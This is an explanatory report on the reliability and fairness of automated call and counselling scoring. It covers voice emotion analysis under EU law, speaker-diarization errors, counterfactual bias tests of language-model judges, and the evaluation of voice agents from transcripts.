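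NAIH could find the bank in breach without knowing the error rate. A company that wants to analyse millions of private conversations should be the one to show that the analysis works. Even a low error rate can affect many people at that scale. At NAIH's annual conference in December 2022, where one official presented the bank decision, another speaker said that facial recognition with an error rate of 0.01% would misidentify hundreds of people in stations or airports that millions use. Software that infers anger from a phone line almost certainly has a higher error rate.

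With an error rate, the bank could have estimated how many of the callers it flagged were actually dissatisfied. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 500 of 10,000 callers are dissatisfied. The software correctly flags 80% of them, or 400 people, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,500, or 950 people. Only about 30% of the 1,350 flagged callers are then dissatisfied.

This list is useful for choosing which customers to call back, because only 5% of customers picked at random would be dissatisfied. It would be a terrible way to rate staff. If the bank counted each flag against the employee who took the call, 950 of the 1,350 marks against staff would be for customers who had no complaint, and many of the other 400 would be for customers angry about a fee the employee didn't set.

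Budapest Bank could have measured this more easily than most companies, because its staff were already ringing people on the list. But those calls would have been a poor test. Staff rang to find out why customers were dissatisfied, and most people can think of a reason when asked why they are unhappy with their bank. A fairer test would include customers from the middle and bottom of the list, hide the rankings from the staff who rang them, and open with a neutral question such as "How did your call go?"

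The bank would also have had to decide what counted as a correct answer. What a customer says they felt, how a listener interprets the recording and whether the customer later closes the account can conflict. If the purpose is to keep customers, account closure is probably the best measure, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the customer felt. The bank would also have had to save the software's results, since the system kept them for only 45 days and a customer might leave months later.

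### What EU law now says

The Budapest Bank decision applied general privacy law. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety purposes. In *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*, Fisher (2026) lists call-centre products that the ban could affect, including quality tools that score an agent's tone, analytics that flag stress, and coaching systems said to assess emotional delivery.

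The ban depends on the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system as one that infers a person's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include characteristics of the voice. Software that infers anger from pitch or volume meets this definition, even if the vendor sells it as "sentiment analysis", but software that labels a transcript negative because of its words does not. Budapest Bank's software would be covered because it measured speed, volume and tone. A product that has dropped its tone measures, as Nice says its own has, probably wouldn't be.

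The ban depends on the kind of data a system uses, not on how accurate its results are. It doesn't help an agent who loses points because speech recognition misheard her accent, since the score uses only her words. Another part of the Act may help her, because it classes AI systems for evaluating workers' performance as high-risk. The stricter rules for such systems are due to apply from 2 December 2027.

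Customers have less protection than employees. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions by voice, but it may track customers' anger or impatience. Emotion recognition that falls outside the ban is also high-risk, so the same December 2027 date applies to it. Since 2 August 2026, the Act's general transparency rules have required companies to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. A bank that left this out to keep its introductions short would now break the Act as well as the GDPR.

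Permission to analyse customers doesn't make the results reliable. Fisher imagines a customer who rings her bank about a transaction she doesn't recognise. Her voice is shaky and she speaks fast, so the software labels her "frustrated" and sends her to a team that tries to stop customers leaving. She is afraid of fraud and needs someone who can block her card. The software may have correctly detected that she was upset, but it didn't identify the reason, so it sent her to the wrong team.

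The different rules for agents and customers also create a technical problem, because both voices are on the same call. If each voice is recorded on its own channel, a company can analyse the caller's and skip the agent's. With a single mixed recording, it has to rely on software to tell the speakers apart (diarization), and each time the software labels the agent's speech as the caller's, the company runs an emotion analysis on an employee.

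## Counselling and call-centre recordings: crediting words to the wrong speaker

Diarization errors also change scores, so an agent can lose marks for a customer's insult or gain them for a customer's thanks. The fullest account of this problem comes from counselling, where researchers built software that scored therapists from recordings and checked how often it had confused therapist and client in each session.

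### How words end up with the wrong person

When both voices are recorded on one channel, the software first finds the stretches that contain speech and cuts them into short pieces. It then computes a voice "fingerprint" for each piece, which is a list of numbers describing how the voice sounds. Finally, it groups pieces with similar fingerprints, and each group should contain one person's speech.

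The software has trouble telling two people apart when their voices have similar fingerprints, or when they talk at once and their voices mix. Short replies are also hard, because a "yeah" or "no" contains too little sound for a reliable fingerprint. Crediting one to the wrong speaker can matter, since a "no" may settle whether a customer agreed to buy something.

Matching the words to speakers can add more errors. Speech recognition and diarization are usually separate programs with slightly different timings, and a further step assigns each word to the speaker whose stretch of speech overlaps it most. *DiarizationLM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one person says "good morning" and the other answers "how are you". A small timing error is enough to assign the "how" to the first person.

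The software has now separated the words into two groups, but it still has to identify which group is the agent's. In *A Deep Learning System for Sentiment Analysis of Service Calls*, Jia and SungChu (2020) worked with 500 calls to a health-benefits call centre and identified the agent by searching for phrases such as "How can I help". That search would miss an agent who opened with "What's gone wrong today?" and might mistake a customer who asked "How can I help you find my file?" for the agent.

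The roles mattered because Jia and SungChu counted a customer's utterance as negative if it expressed anger or a complaint, but an agent's if it showed the agent was unable to help. Their program also sent long calls to a human annotator if it rated over 40% of the customer's utterances negative, or over 20% of the agent's, so swapping the speakers could change which calls a person checked. Jia and SungChu said overlapping speech and similar voices caused wrong speaker labels, though they called such errors rare.

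Rules like theirs are still in use. Akram, Htait and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue to Detection*, built a fraud detector for insurance claims and tested it on synthetic calls. It treats the first speaker as the agent, and can fall back on scripted openings or key phrases. This suits incoming calls, but when an agent rings a customer, the customer usually says "hello" first. The detector also checks for one voice behind more than four customer profiles, so if it labelled the same agent as the customer on five claims, it could raise the fraud scores of five honest people.

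### Measuring the errors

The usual measure is the diarization error rate, or DER:

DER = (missed speech + false alarms + speaker confusion) / total speech

All the quantities are lengths of time. Missed speech is speech the software didn't detect, a false alarm is silence or noise it labelled as speech, and speaker confusion is speech it credited to the wrong person. Suppose a call contains 300 seconds of speech. The software misses 15 seconds, labels 9 seconds of silence as speech and credits 12 seconds to the wrong person. The DER is 36/300, or 12%. Speaker confusion accounts for only 4 percentage points of that, but it usually matters most for scoring an agent.

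The groups have no names, so evaluators match them to the real speakers in whichever way gives the lowest error. With two speakers, confusion can't go much above 50%, because swapping the groups would lower it. A figure near 50% means the software did about as well as guessing the speaker of each piece at random.

Matching in this way also hides reversed roles. If the software separates two voices perfectly but swaps the agent and customer labels, the ordinary DER is zero, even though every word has the wrong role. *Speaker Role and Language Diarization for Analyzing Multilingual Interviews for Language Proficiency* (2026) uses a version of DER that counts speech assigned to the wrong role, such as interviewer instead of respondent. By that measure, the same call would have 100% confusion.

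The word-level version is closer to what a judge reading a transcript receives:

Word-level DER = recognised words with the wrong speaker / all recognised words

"Recognised" here includes words the software transcribed as a different word, but not words it left out or added. The measure gives every word equal weight, so crediting the wrong speaker with an "um" counts as much as crediting them with a "sorry".

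A company with a bad transcript may also want to know whether the errors come from the speaker labels or the speech recognition. *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (von Neumann, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) proposes computing the word error rate for each speaker's combined words, then computing it again with the speaker labels corrected. The difference between the two rates is the error caused by speaker confusion.

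### Software that scored counselling sessions

*Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (Flemotomos, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) describes a system for assessing motivational interviewing, a style of therapy that helps clients resolve mixed feelings about changes such as drinking less. Trained raters can take two hours to score a 20-minute session, so most therapists get little feedback after their initial training. Several members of the team had stakes in Lyssn.io, a company that makes tools for this kind of assessment.

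Two microphones hung from the ceiling of each office. The software combined their signals, found the speech and sorted it into exactly two groups of similar-sounding pieces. It then transcribed the words and compared each group with two statistical models, one of how therapists talk and one of how clients talk. It gave each group the role whose model better predicted its words.

The software then divided the therapist's speech into utterances and gave each utterance one of nine labels, such as open question or simple reflection (repeating back what the client has said). It also scored the whole session from 1 to 5 on each of six qualities, including empathy. The therapist received a report with these results, each person's share of the talking time and an overall score on a 12-point scale.

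Between September 2017 and March 2020 the team collected 5,097 recordings at a US university's counselling centre. People transcribed and scored 188 sessions, and the team set aside 112 of them as two test sets. Speaker confusion averaged 6.9% in one set and 7.8% in the other. The full diarization error rates were higher, at 21.0% and 17.7%, but most of that was false alarms, because the software joined speech across short pauses to help the speech recognition.

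Confusion averaged below 8%, but when the team calculated it for each session separately, a few sessions were above 45%. Diarization had essentially failed on those sessions, although the transcribers hadn't reported any particular trouble with the audio.

Errors in grouping the speakers also caused errors in assigning their roles. The role step made no mistakes in any test session when it was given the correct speaker groups, but with the software's own groups it reversed the roles in seven of the 92 sessions in the second set. Confusion averaged 42.5% in those seven, so each group mixed both people's speech and neither role really fitted.

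The effect on the utterance labels was large. Flemotomos and colleagues compared how many utterances of each type the software and the human raters found per session. Across the nine types, the rank correlation averaged 0.45, where 1 means both ranked the sessions in the same order. It rose to 0.57 when the team left out 16 sessions that had failed the system's quality checks. In several of those 16, the software had attributed almost all of the speech to the client.

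The session scores changed less. For empathy, the software matched the human score 58.6% of the time using hand-made transcripts and 58.0% using its own. For collaboration, the figure fell from 43.7% to 34.6%, though some of that drop may come from misheard words.

The empathy result is less reassuring than it looks because the software computed the session scores from word frequencies across both speakers, so swapping the speaker labels would barely affect them. A client's words could therefore raise or lower the therapist's empathy score even if every label was right.

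Speaker errors also affect language models that grade conversations. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) tested such judges on a set of recordings that no longer had separate audio for each role. The software had assigned 16.1% of the segments to the wrong speaker. For a judge that used only the language, correcting these labels without changing any words raised the correlation with expert ratings from 0.40 to 0.49.

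### What an average can hide

Suppose a call centre has 100 calls of equal length. In 95 of them the software gives 5% of the words to the wrong person, and in the other five it gives 50%. The average is

(95 × 5% + 5 × 50%) / 100 = 7.25%

No call matches this average. Most are slightly better, but in five of every hundred the speaker labels are no better than chance. A manager who saw only the average might think every call had about one word in fourteen credited to the wrong speaker, which a sensible judge could often still score correctly. If the centre scores 20,000 calls a month at the same rates, 1,000 of them get a score based on random speaker labels.

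*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports diarization error rates (DERs) ranging from 0.4% to about 22% across seven city meetings. The highest rates came from one city's noisier committee sessions. The annotators started from the software's labels and corrected them, so they may have missed some errors.

To find the bad calls, somebody has to label the speakers in a sample by hand and look at the error in each call. A small sample can easily miss them. If 5% of calls are bad, a random sample of 20 will contain none 36% of the time. With 60 calls, the chance of missing them all falls to about 5%.

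How much a swap matters depends on the conversation. In an invented call, a customer says, "I waited in all morning and nobody rang." The agent replies, "I'm sorry, I should have called you," and the customer says, "Well, please don't let it happen again." Under the rubric, an agent passes by apologising for the missed call, as this one did. If the software swaps the speakers, it credits the apology to the customer and the agent fails. The agent also appears to have told a customer off, and could lose marks for courtesy.

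A reader couldn't spot the mistake from the transcript alone, because agents do sometimes wait for customers to ring back. A language model could apply the rubric correctly to the swapped version and still fail an agent who met the rubric's requirements.

### Error rates on telephone calls in 2025 and 2026

The counselling figures are dated, but newer systems still make these errors. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) compared five leading models on 196.6 hours of varied audio in several languages. The best had a diarization error rate (DER) of 11.2%. Missed speech was the main cause of error, followed by speaker confusion.

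For telephone speech, Karl and Karl (2026), in *Kezek*, tested pyannote, a widely used open-source toolkit, and the first stage of their own system, Kezek. They used the first five minutes of 128 calls from CallHome, a collection of phone conversations from 1997:

| System | Missed speech | False alarms | Speaker confusion | DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pyannote | 10.5% | 4.3% | 3.6% | 18.4% |
| Kezek, first stage | 5.1% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 30.1% |

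Pyannote has a clearly better DER than Kezek, but Kezek gives less speech to the wrong person and misses less. Karl and Karl set Kezek to detect speech very readily so that it would keep short replies, and they think some of its false alarms are real sounds the human annotators left out. A call centre that chose on DER alone might pick the system that mixes up its agents and customers more often.

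Confusion of 2 to 4% also looks worse when errors are counted per call. Karl and Karl found that at least one ten-second window, long enough for an apology or an insult, went to the wrong person in 14% of calls with the full Kezek system and in 20% with a rival pipeline built on pyannote. When one person spoke over the other for less than a second, Kezek kept 80% of these short replies on the correct speaker's track, and the rival kept 71%.

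Word-level figures are in the same range. In results added in 2026, Wang and colleagues used a language model to correct a system's speaker labels. The share of words credited to the wrong speaker fell from 5.3% to 3.0% on one set of telephone calls and from 7.7% to 4.9% on CallHome. None of these tests used call-centre recordings, where turns may be more orderly but headsets and background chatter cause other problems.

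### Remedies and their limits

The best remedy is to record each person separately. *Beyond Aggregate WER* (2026), which studied online Spanish classes, found an attribution error of 2.64% for the participant labels that Zoom supplied. Five programs that worked from the sound had diarisation error rates (DERs) of 12.0 to 18.9%. The measures differ, so the exact gap means little, but Zoom has an advantage because it receives each participant's sound over a separate connection.

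But separate channels don't guarantee accurate labels. Karl and Karl trained on conversations in which each person had their own close microphone, which also picked up the other person. The labels supplied with the recordings relied on loudness, so they counted this leaked sound as speech. The supposed speaker said no words in 29% of the time marked as active. A model trained on these labels swapped the speakers in 36 to 46% of conversations. The figure fell to about 3% once Karl and Karl counted sound as speech only if one of the speaker's own transcribed words was nearby. A call centre could have a similar problem with customers on speakerphone, and a single customer channel doesn't separate a couple sharing one phone.

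When a call has already been recorded on one channel, software can use the words to correct the speaker labels. India, Hernando and Fonollosa (2025), in *Language Modelling for Speaker Diarization in Telephonic Interviews*, combined words and voice on telephone surveys and cut the word-level error by 84% compared with a voice-only system. Surveys are close to ideal for this because the interviewer's questions are known in advance and the customer often answers with yes, no or a score.

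Wang and colleagues give a language model the labelled transcript and have it move misplaced words to the right speaker. A separate program then copies only the new speaker labels back to the original transcript, so the model can't change the wording. The model needs training for the task. In their original tests, a model without that training raised the word-level error from 5.3% to 12.0%, partly because it deleted large chunks of text.

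Even a trained model had trouble with four-person meetings. When it relabelled runs of up to five words, it corrected the speaker for 585 words and introduced errors in 397. On longer runs, it corrected 328 and introduced errors in 1,547. If a word is credited to the wrong person on a two-person call, there is only one other possible speaker, but in a four-person meeting it's often unclear from the text which of the other three was talking. Wang and colleagues solved most of this problem by training the model not to relabel long runs.

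Text-based correction poses a further risk when a judge will score the transcript, because the corrector relies on what each role normally says. *Iterative LLM-based improvement for French Clinical Interview Transcription and Speaker Diarization* (2026) describes prompts that tell a language model what to expect of each speaker. In one, the neuropsychologist gives instructions and asks test questions, while the patient responds and may express fatigue. This is sensible for most sessions. But if an agent snaps at a customer, a corrector that expects agents to be polite could attribute the rude remark to the customer. The transcript would read more naturally, but the judge would not penalise the agent for her rudeness.

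The third remedy is to detect bad recordings and refuse to score them, which the counselling system did with a few simple rules. The most important rule required each speaker to have at least 10% of the talking time, and all 16 test sessions that failed the quality checks failed this rule. Their therapists would have seen an error message instead of a report. Of all 5,097 recordings, 4,268 passed every check, and some of the rest were accidental recordings rather than therapy.

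The rule could therefore flag some of the failures, but Flemotomos and colleagues don't say how many of the sessions above 45% it caught. It works when the software assigns nearly all the speech to one person. If the therapist spoke for 20 minutes and the client for 30, and the software divided the pieces at random, each "speaker" would have about 25 minutes. The rule would miss that session because the split looks like a healthy conversation.

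Confidence scores for individual segments can help with such cases. *On the calibration of powerset speaker diarization models* (2024) found that low-confidence stretches had more errors and more overlapping speech. In *Investigating Confidence Estimation Measures for Speaker Diarization*, Chowdhury, Misra and colleagues (2024) found that, with the best scoring methods, the lowest-scoring 10% of segments contained about 30% of the errors. A reviewer who listened to those segments would find about three times as many errors as in a random 10%, but would miss the other 70% or so.

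## Observe.AI: changing irrelevant details to test language-model scoring

Even a transcript that attributes every word to the right speaker can mislead a judge, because it contains details that shouldn't affect the score. In a February 2026 study, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at Observe.AI, which sells call scoring, tested 18 language models on 3,000 real transcripts. They changed 13 kinds of detail one at a time to see whether the scores changed. Some concerned the agent's gender, ethnicity, religion or disability. Others were context that a scoring system might hold, such as the agent's past scores, job title and coaching notes, the customer's status, or the weather. The rest concerned the agent's style, including directness, politeness, formality and displayed empathy.

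### Two versions of one call

Each test used a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of one conversation that differ only in a detail that should not affect the score. To make a pair, a language model found the turns that revealed something about the agent, such as a customer calling her "ma'am". The software then made one kind of change, such as replacing the name "Monica" with "Dmitri Volkov" or adding a line in which the agent mentions using a screen reader. To test the effect of past scores and other context, it left the conversation unchanged and put a header above it, such as "Agent's past 10 QA reviews: 65 → 80".

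Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, checked whether each rewritten call kept its original meaning, and the researchers discarded the ones it rejected, including 16% of the versions with added ethnic phrases and 20% of those with added religious ones. People then audited the results and rejected no more than 2.4% in any category.

Next, each judge answered the yes-or-no rubric questions and wrote coaching notes for every version. With the notes, it gave two scores out of 100, one for the agent's strengths and one for improvement. An improvement score of 100 means the agent had little to improve.

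Mayilvaghanan and colleagues summarised the differences with two measures:

Flip rate = pairs in which the yes-or-no verdict reversed / all pairs

Mean score difference = sum of the differences between paired scores, ignoring plus and minus signs / all pairs

Here is an invented set of five calls in which only the agent's name changes:

| Call | Verdict, "John" | Verdict, "Sathya" | Score, "John" | Score, "Sathya" | Difference |
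|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | No | No | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 55 | 65 | 10 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 90 | 87 | 3 |

The verdict changed on calls 2 and 4, so the flip rate is 2/5, or 40%. The mean absolute score difference is 30/5, or 6 points. Yet both names had three passes and an average score of 67, so neither name was favoured overall.

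The study's main results are unsigned, so they show how much a detail affected the scores but not whom it hurt. The direction matters to an agent because reversals in both directions tend to cancel out over hundreds of calls, while a small bias against her name would lower her average for as long as the centre used that judge.

### Which details changed the verdicts

Averaged over all the details, flip rates ranged from 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 13.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. The table gives the average across models for most of the details. All 18 models scored the real calls, and eight also scored computer-generated calls.

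| Detail changed | Flip rate, real calls | Flip rate, generated calls |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Ethnicity, name only | 6.0% | 5.7% |
| Ethnicity, name and phrases | 9.7% | 7.7% |
| Religion, name only | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| Religion, name and phrases | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| Past scores | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| Past coaching notes | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Customer's status | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Directness | 7.6% | 9.1% |
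| Politeness | 6.9% | 7.7% |
| Formality | 7.1% | 10.9% |
| Displayed empathy | 7.9% | 9.6% |

Changing only the agent's name had less effect than also adding phrases that suggested the agent's background, such as "Gracias" or "Inshallah". Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that the models still have implicit biases, and suggest that safety training has mostly dealt with explicit ones. Their explanation is plausible. The result is bad news for agents who use such phrases at work, because a company can hide their names from the judge much more easily than their way of speaking.

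But some of the added phrases changed more than the agent's apparent background. In one published example, a customer reports a scam, and the agent in the rewritten version calls it "a real 'a dime a dozen' story these days". The phrase was meant to make the agent sound white, but it also makes her sound as if she doesn't care, and a human supervisor could reasonably mark her down for it. If lines like that passed the meaning check, some of the extra flips were justified because the agent handled the rewritten call worse.

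The ranking of the models is also less reliable because it changed between real and generated calls. Claude Sonnet 4 did best of the 18 on real calls, but on the generated calls its average flip rate across the table's categories and the remaining details was 9.8%, second worst of the eight models. The researchers' finding that larger models are generally fairer also held up less well on generated calls. Amazon's Nova Pro did better than the smaller Nova Lite on real calls (9.9% against 10.8%) but worse on generated ones (7.8% against 5.6%). A call centre choosing a judge would do better to run the test on its own calls than to pick the best model from this study.

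### Politeness, formality and displayed empathy

The language models seem to rely much less on set phrases than phrase rules do. One edit turned "I'm sorry to hear that your package is delayed" into "Your package is delayed." A rule that gave credit for "sorry to hear that" would lose its match every time, but the language models reversed their verdicts in only 7 to 8% of pairs when politeness, formality or empathy changed.

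The flip rates on real calls may understate the effect, because those calls averaged 196 turns and an edit to a few turns can easily get lost. On the generated calls, which averaged 36 turns, the flip rates were higher for style but slightly lower for gender and names. We would expect the higher style rates if long calls dilute a change in style. This isn't strong evidence, though, because the average flip rates for real and generated calls cover different sets of models, and the generated calls differ in other ways too.

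The edits also cleaned up the real transcripts, which speech recognition had left unpunctuated and full of errors. One agent appears to say "are is soon unable able to cancel our refund". In the version meant to be less direct, she says, "I'm afraid the payments are completed, and we can't cancel or refund them directly". A judge could change its verdict here simply because her words are now intelligible.

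Style is relevant to some of the study's questions. On whether the agent matched the customer's tone, the guidance is to answer no if the agent sounded "robotic, scripted, or overly formal". A judge that changes its answer from yes to no after an edit makes the agent overly formal is therefore following the rubric. On whether the customer had a positive experience, courteous or empathetic language counts towards a yes.

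For other questions, such as whether the agent read out a customer's date of birth before the customer gave it, her politeness should make no difference to the answer. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues make this distinction, saying that displayed empathy may affect coaching feedback but shouldn't affect whether the agent resolved the issue. However, their style figures pool all 30 questions, 20 of which they class as subjective, so a flip rate of 7% includes some correct changes of verdict as well as mistakes. Separate figures for the factual questions would be a much cleaner test for lexical triggers.

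### How many flips are noise

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some verdicts would reverse even if nobody changed the transcript. When Mayilvaghanan and colleagues scored the same transcripts repeatedly, an average of 3.8% of verdicts reversed, well below the rates in the table.

The average combines judges that behaved very differently. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed 1.3% of its verdicts on unchanged transcripts and 5.4% on edited ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku reversed none on unchanged transcripts and 10.6% on edited ones, so noise can't explain its reversals. DeepSeek-R1 reversed 9.0% on unchanged transcripts and 10.9% on edited ones, so most of its apparent bias may be inconsistency.

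The researchers had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero for most models. This reduces noise but doesn't remove it. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, then repeated the test unchanged. The verdict changed on 21.2% of prompts, while the total score moved by about one point. Each verdict was a win, tie or loss, so it had more ways to change than a yes or no.

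When a language model judges the same item repeatedly, its verdicts tend to differ mostly on close calls. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 items ten times each. Its verdicts were unanimous on 40 of them, and on the other ten, about a third of the comparisons between runs showed a disagreement. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in two small GPT models at a temperature of 1. They reversed about 14% of their verdicts on average, but their verdicts never changed on roughly 30% of the questions and were close to random on the least consistent ones. The closest match to call scoring is *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which tested a yes-or-no judge called Jev. Over five runs on the same set of answers, Jev changed its verdict on about 3% of items, and it had put the probability of a yes near 50% for all of them.

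A flip rate therefore depends partly on how many borderline calls are in the sample. Suppose a judge returns yes for a borderline call 60% of the time, whatever the agent's name. If it scores the two versions once each, the verdicts will differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, without any bias. Scoring each version ten times and comparing the share of yes answers would distinguish bias from random variation much better.

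Some calls are borderline only because the question is vague. *Observe.AI at ACL 2026* (Vepa, 2026) describes another of the company's projects, in which researchers looked at a model's wrong answers and asked which question it seemed to have answered instead. Rewriting the criteria accordingly improved results on eight of 12 questions.

Scoring an unchanged transcript twice still isn't a complete control, because any edit changes the wording as well as the detail of interest. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this with multiple-choice medical questions. Swapping the patient's gender changed a small model's answer 14.9% of the time, and rephrasing a sentence changed it 14.1% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. The first figure alone would have suggested serious bias. A larger model changed its answer after only 7.4% of gender swaps,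 but this was significantly more often than after rephrasing.

Observe.AI's repeated scoring used identical text, so it couldn't measure this sensitivity to wording. The 6.8% flip rate for gender is higher than the 3.8% for unchanged transcripts, but we would need the rate for harmless rephrasing to know how much of the gap is due to gender.

The results for individual models are also less certain than the averages across 18 models, because the samples appear to be small. Most of the individual flip rates for formality are multiples of 1/121 (1.65%, 3.31% and 4.96%, for example), which suggests that each was calculated from about 121 comparisons. A rate of 7.4% would then mean nine reversals, with a margin of error of nearly five percentage points either way.

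### Why an accurate judge can still be unfair

Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also compared the models' verdicts on the original transcripts with labels from human annotators. Models with similar accuracy had different flip rates. GPT-5 mini was 81.2% accurate with a flip rate of 6.3%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was 79.5% accurate with a flip rate of 10.6%.

Accuracy measures how often a judge agrees with people, while the flip rate measures how often its own answers change when irrelevant details do. A judge that answered yes to everything would never flip, but it would be right only about half the time on this study's data, because the researchers balanced the set between yes and no answers.

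If an edit doesn't change the right answer, exactly one of the two verdicts in every flipped pair is wrong, so the flip rate can't be higher than the sum of the two error rates. Suppose a judge gets 20% of the original calls wrong and 20% of the edited ones. Its flip rate can be anywhere from zero, if it errs on the same calls both times, to 40%, if it never errs on the same call twice. Two judges that are each about 80% accurate can therefore have very different flip rates.

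High accuracy limits how often irrelevant details can flip a judge's answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier, which the researchers ranked as the two fairest models, were 93.2% and 93.8% accurate. If a model had an error rate of 7% on both versions, its flip rate could be at most 14%. But a call centre that has measured only accuracy won't know how much of this unfairness remains.

A judge can give repeatable verdicts and still be swayed by irrelevant details. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of 17 judges on a common set of test questions, but its verdict changed on 18.9% of items when the two answers it was comparing swapped places. Newer models were generally less sensitive to the order. On a harder set of questions, the share fell from 14.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 8.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it was only 2.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Observe.AI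 figures probably overstate how easily irrelevant details change the best current models' verdicts, but the test is still inexpensive to run. It also works on reward models, by changing an answer's length or layout.

### Past scores and coaching notes

Coaching notes had the largest effect in the study. When a header included a note that the agent had previously needed coaching, or had excelled, the judges reversed 16.4% of their verdicts on the same calls. Their improvement scores moved by an average of 25.6 points out of 100, compared with 14.9 points when the header gave the agent's past scores.

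For comparison, the researchers also tried headers about the weather, the phone system and the queue, which moved the improvement score by 6.9 points. So adding any text has some effect, but an agent's history has a much larger one. The evidence that past scores change yes-or-no verdicts is weaker. On the generated calls, past scores reversed 5.5% of verdicts, fewer than the 6.9% reversed by the comparison headers.

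This pull towards an earlier judgment is called anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) describes a careful test for it, in which the earlier scores are assigned at random so that they contain no information about the answer. The histories in the Observe.AI study were also invented, and the researchers attached different ones to the same call, so the histories were not a good reason for a judge to change its verdict.

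A call's score is supposed to be evidence about that call. A judge that also considers the agent's real history might be right more often, because an agent who handled her last ten calls well probably handled this one well too. But if the score partly repeats last month's scores, a manager will count two bad months in a row as two pieces of evidence when they are little more than one.

An early mistake can then reinforce itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge wrongly fails 10% of an agent's good calls, but 20% if her file contains a critical note. Over 100 good calls, the note leads to ten extra failures. Her supervisor will probably take those as proof that the note was right and keep it on her file.

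In the earlier cases, judges went wrong because they lacked relevant facts about the call. When an agent says "I can't change that booking from here", for example, the judge needs to know that her screen had locked the booking. A coaching note doesn't belong in the prompt, because it is somebody's opinion of her other calls. The customer's status belongs there if the company's policy gives premium customers a refund and the question is whether the agent followed the policy, but not if the question is whether she listened.

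Vendors have a commercial reason to give an automated judge more context, since it makes the product sound better informed. Observe.AI's *Redefining QA* advertises a system that "leverages historical call data and detailed agent configurations". The judge may see an agent's old scores when it marks a new call, or the history may only help to set up the rubric, so a customer should ask how the system uses it.

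### Telling the judge to be fair

The researchers also prompted eight of the models to be fair, telling them to treat every transcript as anonymous and to disregard the agent's identity, history and style. Flip rates fell for seven of the eight, by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, and rose by 0.3 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average fall was 2.4 points, which is worthwhile for a few lines of text, but most of the flips remained.

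Even this gain may not reflect better judging. The judges' prompt included instructions not to reward or penalise politeness, formality or emotional tone, although some of the questions are about tone. It also included an instruction to answer "no" whenever the transcript lacked explicit evidence, and a judge that answers "no" more often has fewer chances to flip. The published comparison gives the changes in flip rates and score differences but not in accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the judging improved.

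A simpler remedy for past scores and coaching notes is to leave them out of the prompt. A call centre can also replace every agent's name with "Agent" before the judge sees the transcript. It can't remove an agent's way of speaking, because her words are also the evidence of how she treated the customer.

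## Voice-agent tests: judges that see the transcript but not the call

Developers often test a voice agent, an AI system that talks to callers, by having a language model judge a transcript of the call. The transcript can differ from what the caller or the agent heard, and supplying the judge with facts missing from the transcript is harder than removing details from its prompt.

Many voice agents are a chain of three programs, known as a cascade: speech recognition, a language model that writes a reply, and a program that reads the reply aloud. Suppose a caller named Kin gives her name, speech recognition writes "Kim", and the language model searches for Kim and finds no booking. A judge that has the caller's actual words will blame the language model for searching for the wrong name. If the judge has only the transcript, the search will look sensible, and the judge may not notice that the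 system failed Kin.

Errors in the agent's speech are even harder to see. If the language model writes the right confirmation code but the speech program garbles a letter, the caller writes down the wrong code even though the text is correct.

Transcripts also leave out tone. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested voice agents on pairs of recordings in which the same words, delivered differently, called for different actions. A system that uses only the words can't get both recordings right, and a judge that reads only the transcript can't tell which action each one called for.

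### Two models and three people score the same calls

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as judges with three trained annotators. The researchers work at Sprinklr, which sells customer-service software. They used 242 test conversations, 120 about retail orders and 122 about phone service. The annotators read the log of each call next to an ideal version of the conversation and marked speech-recognition errors. Each case took them about 24 to 36 minutes.

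The human judges also worked from logs, so the study compares how people and automated judges read logs. It can't show what either would have concluded from the recordings.

The table shows the telecom scores given by the two judges and by the annotator Singh and colleagues used as the human baseline. Each score is an average over three versions of the test, which differed in what the voice agent knew about the customer.

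| Measure (telecom) | Annotator | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency (fewest turns needed / turns taken) | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.985 |
| Goal reached after a recognition error | 0.051 | 0.270 | 0.317 |
| Irreversible actions taken only after confirmation | 0.993 | 0.199 | 0.186 |
| Confirmations requested when required | 0.860 | 0.187 | 0.204 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.666 | 0.415 | 0.926 |

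The judges came close to the annotator on turn efficiency, with human-to-judge ratios of 0.83 to 0.97, but this measure was easy to match. Both judges' averages were close to 1, so a judge that always gave full marks would have done nearly as well.

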